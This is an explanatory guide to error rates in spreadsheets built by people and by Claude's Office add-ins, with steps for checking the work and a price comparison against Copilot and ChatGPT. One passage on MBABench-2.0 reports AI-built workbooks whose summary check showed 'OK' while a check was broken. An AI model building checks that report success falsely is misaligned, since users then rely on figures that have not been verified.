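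### How often people make errors

Raymond Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. They made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. The paper also collects detailed inspections, many by audit firms, of 85 spreadsheets in real use. The inspectors found errors in 94% of these spreadsheets.

Across the experiments covered in *What We Know; What We Think* (2008), 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

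The exact rate of spreadsheet errors is uncertain. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) points out that the usual estimate, that about 5% of formulas in real-world spreadsheets contain errors, came from five studies of only 43 spreadsheets, some of them quite informal.

Panko's 3.9% can't be fairly compared with the roughly 10% of cells that Opus 4.6 got wrong in financial modelling. The tasks were different, and the Claude figure also counts correct formulas that gave a wrong value because of a mistake elsewhere. The evidence doesn't establish whether Claude or a competent analyst makes fewer errors, but it does show that spreadsheets built by people need checking too.

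People are also worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, reviewers found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. In one study, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest, fewer than 10% caught three of the others, and nobody found all 14. Panko also found that people were consistently overconfident about their own spreadsheets.

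This matters more with an add-in, because Claude does the building and leaves people with the part they do badly.

### Why a small error rate matters

If Claude edits 200 cells and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The 0.5% rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the error rate for everyday use of the add-in.

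| Error rate per cell | 50 cells | 200 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 3.9% (Panko's average for people) | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The calculation assumes that every cell has the same error rate and that errors in different cells are independent. Real spreadsheets often break both assumptions. If the 200 cells contain ten formulas, each copied across 20 columns, Claude may have only ten chances to make a mistake. At 0.5% per formula, the chance of any error falls to about 5%, but each error affects 20 cells. The expected number of wrong cells is still one.

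In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude's errors in financial modelling were strongly clustered in some workbooks. It got 90% of cells right overall, and a third of its workbooks were perfect. In the rest, about 84% of the cells were right on average. If the errors had been independent, a perfect workbook would have been practically impossible, since the average task involved more than 1,100 cells. One error is therefore a reason to look for more in the same workbook, starting with neighbouring cells and copies of the same formula.

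Errors also matter more in some cells than in others. A wrong discount rate changes the whole valuation, while a wrong date in a footnote may not matter.

### What a random sample can establish

When there are too many cells to check, a random sample can put an upper limit on the error rate. If someone checks 60 randomly chosen cells and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of all the cells are wrong. This is because if 4.9% were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only 5% of the time (0.951⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). For any sample with no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cells checked.

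An error rate of 5% would still mean ten wrong cells in a 200-cell edit. Because the sample of 60 is a large share of the 200, the exact bound is a little lower, at eight wrong cells. If only one cell is wrong, the sample misses it 70% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% in a very large workbook takes about 300 clean cells, and 0.5% takes about 600.

To choose the sample, the user can list the changed cells in a column, put =RAND() beside each one, copy the random numbers and paste them back as values, then sort by them and check the first 60. Picking cells by eye doesn't give a random sample, because people tend to choose the ones on screen or the ones that look important.

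Clustered errors don't invalidate the bound, provided the selection is random, but other things can:

- The checker may miss errors. Someone who recognises only 60% of them, as in Panko's experiments, can claim a bound of about 8% instead of 5%.
- The list may be incomplete. If Claude left out a row of costs, no cell on the list shows it.
- The workbook may change. The result doesn't carry over to later edits or to another file.

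Checking a sample works best for long lists of similar entries, such as 2,000 invoices that Claude sorted into categories. In a financial model, it is better to check every important input and result, check each distinct formula once, and then confirm that each formula is consistent along its row.

### Checking the work, in order

Anthropic advises against using the Excel add-in without human review for final client work, or without verification for calculations that an audit depends on. The steps below suit both kinds of work. For a rough internal estimate, steps 1, 4 and 5 may be enough.

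1. Keep a copy of the original from before Claude's first edit, and leave it closed.

2. List the changed cells. Claude can draft the list, but the user should confirm it by comparing the workbook with the copy. Some business editions of Office for Windows include a tool for this, Spreadsheet Compare. A comparison of values alone misses any formula that Claude replaced with its current result, so the comparison has to cover formulas too. Excel's FORMULATEXT function displays them as text. Changes outside the area the user asked about deserve attention first.

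3. Search for typed numbers where formulas should be. In Excel, Find & Select, Go To Special, Constants selects the cells in a range that contain typed values. It doesn't find a number inside a formula, such as the typed 10% in the earlier valuation. Claude can list those, but it may miss some. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Opus 4.6 corrected only about 40% of the cells affected by this kind of error.

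4. Reconcile the totals with a figure from outside the workbook, such as the published accounts, a bank statement or last month's report. Checks that an AI builds into a workbook often compare its own calculations with each other. The *MBABench-2.0* researchers also found dozens of workbooks whose summary cell could show "OK" while a check was broken. In one, the formula counted cells containing "FAIL" and ignored those showing #VALUE!. It is safer to look at each check than to rely on the summary.

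5. Change one input and predict the result. Writing the prediction down first makes it harder to accept whatever appears. In the earlier valuation, doubling the first year's cash flow should exactly double the company's value, because every later cash flow depends on it. If the value rises by less, part of the model isn't responding. This change wouldn't reveal the typed discount rate, so each main input needs its own test.

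Trying an extreme but possible input value is also worthwhile. In one *MBABench-2.0* task, Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork made the only workbook with all 130 answers right, but that workbook broke when key inputs changed a lot.

6. Trace figures to their sources. The user should check every figure that the decision depends on and a random sample of the rest. Each figure needs the right measure, period and unit as well as the right digits, since a balance can easily pass for a cash movement. Figures in a slide or memo need tracing back to the current workbook, where they may have changed since Claude copied them.

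7. Have a second person review anything that leaves the organisation. The reviewer should get the original request and the source documents, and should work out what the request means before opening the workbook. Someone who starts from Claude's summary may adopt the same misreading.

If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors and work independently, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In practice they will probably miss more, because errors that are hard for one person to find tend to be hard for the other. An article from the Society of Actuaries (2008) reports that in Panko's research, groups of four found two-thirds more errors, while working in pairs brought no significant improvement. For a very important model, several separate reviews are therefore better than two people looking at one screen.

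Claude can act as an extra reviewer in a new chat, and its suggestions take little effort to check. But when Opus 4.6 had to find and fix errors without being told where they were, it fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks. Newer models probably do better, but even if Claude reports no errors, its review shouldn't replace any of the seven steps.

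## Choosing between the add-ins and the alternatives

Someone has to check any assistant's work, so the choice depends mostly on where the files are, which licences the organisation already has and how much control its administrators need. A company that already pays for Copilot should try both Copilot and the Claude add-ins on its own files before buying a second assistant. Someone who needs help with one file a month may need neither. The free Claude plan doesn't include the add-ins, but Anthropic lists creating and editing files in a chat among the plan's features.

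### Five products side by side

| | Claude add-ins | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT add-in | Claude for Google Workspace | Claude Sheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per person per month | Pro $20, Max $100, Team $25 or $125 | $21 (up to 300 users) or $30, on top of Microsoft 365 | Free plan or a paid ChatGPT plan | Any paid Claude plan | Any paid Claude plan |
| Usage limits | Five-hour and weekly limits on most plans; Enterprise pays for what it uses | Flat fee, but autonomous agents cost extra | Low on free plans; shared with other agent features on paid ones | Those of the Claude plan | Those of the Claude plan |
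| Apps covered | Excel, PowerPoint, Word, Outlook | The same four and others | Excel, PowerPoint, Word; Google Sheets separately | Google Docs, Sheets, Slides | Its own spreadsheet inside Claude |
| Organisational data | The user's mailbox, and other sources through connectors | Email, chats, meetings and files, with a full licence | Sources connected to the ChatGPT account | Sources connected to the Claude account | Imported or pasted data, with no live connections |
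| Administrative control | Spend limits on Team; activity export and label blocking on Enterprise | Microsoft's admin center and compliance tools | Role-based access and Compliance API for business customers | Activity export and Compliance API on Enterprise | Through the Claude plan |
| Release status, December 2026 | Generally available | Generally available | Generally available | Public beta | Beta |

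These are US list prices before tax. The $21 price for Copilot Business comes from Microsoft. The $30 price for larger organisations comes from Redress Compliance's *Microsoft 365 Copilot pricing in 2026* (2026), and SAMexpert, another licensing specialist, gives the same figure.

Tech Times' *Claude Now Works Inside Excel* (2026) reported that Microsoft charges for Copilot by the token, the unit of text in which AI companies measure usage. This doesn't match Copilot's per-person prices. SAMexpert describes metered charges only for autonomous agents, which use 25 Copilot Credits each time something triggers them.

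### What a Claude plan costs and how far it goes

The $20 Pro plan has five-hour and weekly usage limits. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, Max costs $100 and allows five times as much use as Pro. A newer plan, Ultra, allows ten times Pro's weekly use and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts. Runbear, a software vendor, gives Ultra's price as $200.

Anthropic doesn't give a fixed number of messages, because a message uses more of the allowance when the conversation is long, the files are large or the model is expensive. The Word add-in sends the whole document with every prompt, so a question about a 200-page contract probably uses far more than the same question about a letter. Starting a new chat for each task uses less of the allowance because it keeps each conversation short.

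Pro subscribers must pay extra to use Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model family in the plan table. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on it. Pro subscribers who go without Fable lose little in Excel, where the best Opus model scored within one percentage point of it on Vals AI's modelling test.

When subscribers reach a limit, they can wait for it to reset or continue on usage credits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes these as prepaid use at the rates software developers pay. Setting them up before a deadline can keep a limit from interrupting Claude halfway through an update. Credits bought from 7 December generally expire after 12 months and are mostly non-refundable. The monthly API credits that come with Max and Ultra are separate and don't extend the limits.

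For groups of two or more, Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists standard seats at $25 a month and premium seats at $125, or $20 and $100 with annual billing. A standard seat allows 1.25 times Pro's use per session, and each member has their own limits, so one heavy user doesn't use up the others' allowance. Anthropic doesn't train its models on Team data by default, while individual subscribers have to opt out. For a two-person firm, that is a good reason to pay the extra $5 a month each over Pro.

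Runbear puts an Enterprise seat at $20 a month, billed annually, but Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains that the seat includes no usage. Seats for twenty people would cost $4,800 a year on either Enterprise or annual Team billing, but the Enterprise customer would also pay for all its Claude usage. In return, it gets the activity export, the Compliance API and blocking by sensitivity label.

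Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists a minimum of 20 seats for organizations that buy online and 50 for those that buy through its sales team. Everyone in an organization that buys online shares one prepaid balance, and when it runs out, Claude stops working for all of them until someone buys more. Administrators can set individual spend limits to keep one person from using the whole balance.

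Anthropic's article on the Team plan lists role-based access as included, but its table of plans lists it only for Enterprise. An organisation that needs to give different staff different permissions should confirm which is correct before buying.

### The case for Copilot

Copilot works within the Microsoft contract, file permissions and compliance tools that an organisation on Microsoft 365 already has in place. Claude accounts add a second contract, another set of user settings and another place to look when something goes wrong. With a full licence, Copilot can also draw on a person's email, chats, meetings and files without anyone setting up connectors.

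Claude came under Microsoft's contract only recently. When Copilot first offered Claude models in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that the models ran outside Microsoft's environment under Anthropic's own terms. As late as January 2026, Microsoft (2025) was still warning administrators that its data processing terms, data residency commitments and copyright protection didn't apply to Claude. In March, Microsoft replaced that warning with a notice that Anthropic had become a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf. Guides that repeat the old warning are out of date. Subprocessor status doesn't settle whether Microsoft's residency commitment covers Claude, so a company that must keep data in one region should still ask Microsoft.

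The evidence that Copilot does better work is weak. When Microsoft (2025) announced its 2026 prices, it cited more than 430 million users of its Microsoft 365 apps and wrote that over 90% of Fortune 500 companies trust Copilot. These figures show that many people use Office and that large companies buy Copilot, but they don't measure Copilot's accuracy. Ankura's test was too small to show whether Copilot or Claude's add-in performs better.

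Copilot running Claude isn't equivalent to the add-in, because the software around a model also affects the quality of the workbooks it produces. A company can compare the two products by giving each the same request and a copy of the same workbook, then timing how long each result takes to check and repair.

Eligible Microsoft 365 subscribers can try Copilot's Agent Mode in Word, Excel and PowerPoint without a Copilot licence, according to Microsoft's notice. This version can use the web and files the user refers to, but not the organisation's other data. The full product generally has no free trial, according to Powers's *How does Microsoft 365 Copilot pricing and licensing work?* These descriptions date from March and April, so an administrator should check what the organisation's subscription includes now.

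### The case for the add-ins

The main reasons to choose the add-ins are Skills, the choice of cloud service and a conversation shared across apps. Anthropic's product page advertises all three.

A customer can't have all the advantages of the add-ins at once, because no third-party platform supports cross-app mode. For a bank that runs Claude through Amazon Bedrock to keep its prompts there, the choice of cloud is a strong reason to use the add-ins, but the bank can't share one conversation across the apps.

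No one can yet quantify how reliably Claude transfers figures into a deck or memo. A department that produces the same reporting pack every month could test this with little effort by updating last month's files with Claude and comparing the results with the versions it sent.

The evidence for Skills is also limited, though LLRX's one trial was encouraging. Skills suit an organisation that has repetitive work and someone willing to maintain the instructions, but they add little for a person whose tasks change every week.

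A company can use the add-ins and keep its billing with Microsoft by running them on Claude models in Microsoft Foundry. This weakens the contractual argument for Copilot.

### ChatGPT's add-in

OpenAI's add-in is the closest rival and the cheapest to try. *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the Excel beta to 5 March 2026 and general availability to 5 May, two days before Anthropic's release. According to its Microsoft store listing, *ChatGPT* (OpenAI), the add-in now also works in Word and PowerPoint, and people on the free ChatGPT plan can use it within limits. It has no Outlook version.

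OpenAI lists several limitations that a buyer can test. Native chart editing in PowerPoint, complex templates and custom fonts may not work. Skills saved in ChatGPT don't automatically carry over to the add-in, whereas Claude's do. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations isn't available in the add-in either.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, ChatGPT's add-in shares a usage limit with its other agent features on paid plans, so someone who also writes software with OpenAI's tools may reach the limit sooner. Business customers can buy credits, and their security teams can retrieve prompts and replies through OpenAI's Compliance API.

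OpenAI has another advantage for demanding financial models because Codex, its agent for coding and other long tasks, can work on an open workbook through the Excel add-in. Codex also came first on *MBABench-2.0*, although in that test it built new workbooks instead of editing open ones.

### Claude for Google Workspace and Claude Sheets

A team whose files are in Google Docs, Sheets and Slides would have to convert everything to Office formats and back to use the Microsoft add-ins. Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026) announced a public beta for all paid plans on 6 October. It works much like the Office add-ins, with a side panel, the user's existing connectors and Skills, and a default setting in which Claude asks before each edit. In Docs, larger rewrites appear as suggestion cards that the user applies or dismisses. In Slides, Claude can check for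 overlapping elements and text that is hard to read.

The same Claude subscription covers both sets of add-ins, so a company with some teams on Google and others on Microsoft doesn't pay twice. On Enterprise, the activity export and Compliance API apply to the Google version too. That version has been out for only two months, so important files need backup copies, like those users made during the Excel beta.

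Claude Sheets is a spreadsheet inside Claude that doesn't require an Excel or Google account. Anthropic launched it in beta on 10 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic takes on Google and Microsoft with Claude Sheets*). Colleagues can edit a sheet together while Claude outlines the cells it changes. They can also import Excel files and export the result.

Claude Sheets is too limited for much professional work. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Claude终于对Office全家桶动手了，网友：当年没学Excel是对的* (2026), a sheet can have up to 100,000 cells, or 5,000 rows of 20 columns. It has no pivot tables, macros or live data, and on phones people can do little more than read. Nicholas Lin, the Anthropic product lead, called Claude Sheets "fairly basic" and recommended the Excel or Google add-ins for work that needs full professional features. Claude Sheets is reasonable for an event budget or a hiring tracker,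 but the company valuation from the earlier example should be done in Excel.

### How much time a subscription has to save

At $60 an hour, a minute of work costs $1. A $20 plan therefore breaks even if it saves 20 minutes a month. The time saved is the time the job would take by hand, minus the time spent writing the request, waiting, checking the result and fixing it.

| Plan | Monthly price | Minutes it must save at $60 an hour |
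|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro, billed yearly | $16.67 | 17 |
| Claude Pro, billed monthly | $20 | 20 |
| Copilot Business | $21 | 21 |
| Claude Team, standard seat, billed monthly | $25 | 25 |
| Copilot for larger organisations | $30 | 30 |
| Claude Max | $100 | 100 |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | 200 |

If an hour of someone's time costs $30 instead of $60, every figure in the last column doubles. On Claude Enterprise, each dollar of usage adds a minute at the $60 rate, so a $20 seat with $25 of usage has to save 45 minutes to cover its cost.

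Checking Claude's work can use up most of the time it saves. In Feldman's test, Claude was 45 to 105 minutes faster than a decent analyst would have been, before review. If checking and repairs take 40 minutes, the saving falls to between 5 and 65 minutes, so one such model might or might not save the twenty minutes needed to cover the month's subscription.

Setup time and missed errors also reduce the time the add-in saves. Three hours spent installing it and learning to use it average 15 minutes a month over the first year. If there is also a one-in-ten chance each month of missing an error that takes three hours to fix, that adds an expected 18 minutes, and the $20 plan has to save 53 minutes a month to break even. The error figure is invented, and a wrong number that reaches a client could do far more harm than three hours of lost work.

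Someone who already pays for Copilot owes that fee with or without Claude, so to break even, Claude has to save them 20 minutes a month *beyond what Copilot saves*. A report might take 60 minutes by hand, 35 with Copilot and 30 with Claude, including checking each time. Claude saves 30 minutes over working by hand, so one report a month would cover the price of the plan. But it saves only five minutes over Copilot, so this user needs four reports a month to break even.

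At renewal, the company could consider replacing Copilot with Claude instead of paying for both. Replacing a $30 monthly Copilot licence with a Team seat at $20 a month, billed annually, saves $10 a month, so the company would still break even if Claude saved each user ten minutes less a month than Copilot does. This comparison leaves out anything Copilot does with meetings and chats, which staff may value more than its work in Excel.

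Bundles can make Copilot almost free to add. Collab365's *Microsoft makes Copilot business bundles permanent paid SKUs in July* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot at $23.50, $2.50 more than Copilot Business alone. IntuitionLabs describes a $99 package for large companies, Microsoft 365 E7, that includes Copilot. Staff at such a company should compare Claude with Copilot, even if few of them use Copilot yet.

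Max makes sense mainly for people who keep reaching Pro's limits. It costs $80 more a month, so someone who spends less than that on usage credits is better off staying on Pro. Max is sold only by the month, so trying it doesn't require a year's commitment.

### Microsoft as distributor, rival and customer

Microsoft distributes Claude's add-ins through its store and controls the programming interfaces they need. It also sells Copilot, a competing product that uses Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026) describes Microsoft and Google as backers of Anthropic, whose new products compete with both.

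Until this autumn, Anthropic's Office business mostly added to Microsoft's, since everyone who uses Claude in desktop Excel needs a Microsoft subscription. Claude Sheets doesn't require one. Anthropic's list of plans also includes its own document and slide tools, Claude Docs and Claude Slides, and *Claude now has its own workplace tools* (Simons, 2026) reports that an assistant for video calls is on the way. Microsoft's shares fell 2.2% on the day Anthropic announced Claude Sheets, according to 凤凰网. A one-day fall is better evidence of investors' worries than of whether companies will leave Excel. They are unlikely to leave it for Claude Sheets, because Claude Sheets has no pivot tables.

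Both companies still have reasons to cooperate. Microsoft earns money from Office subscriptions whichever assistant people use, sells Claude models through Foundry and relies on them in Copilot. Anthropic needs Office because its business customers keep their files there. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has deliberately hindered the add-ins, but the autumn faults showed that a change on Microsoft's side can hide chat history or remove an add-in in ways Anthropic cannot fix alone.

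Customers also pay for part of Microsoft's AI even if they use only Claude. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026*, reported that the price of Microsoft 365 E3, a common subscription for large companies, would rise from $36 to $39 per user. Microsoft attributed the increase to AI features such as Copilot Chat and to security and management tools.

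Buying both Copilot and the add-ins gives only partial protection against outages. A fault in Office could stop both, and so could a failure of Anthropic's models if Copilot is running on Claude. If Anthropic's models fail, running Copilot on another company's model would help. If Office fails, staff could upload a copy of the file to Claude's own app, provided the organisation's data rules allow it.

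OpenAI tells its users that Microsoft may be able to read workbook contents, attachments and prompts under the add-in terms of Microsoft's store. Claude's add-ins come through the same store, so a company with very sensitive files should ask both Anthropic and Microsoft whether the same applies to Claude.

A buyer can limit the dependence by keeping finished work in ordinary Office files and storing the text of important Skills outside the add-in. Customers who buy Claude Enterprise online can't remove seats during the contract year, so it is safer to start with the people who passed the break-even test and add others later.
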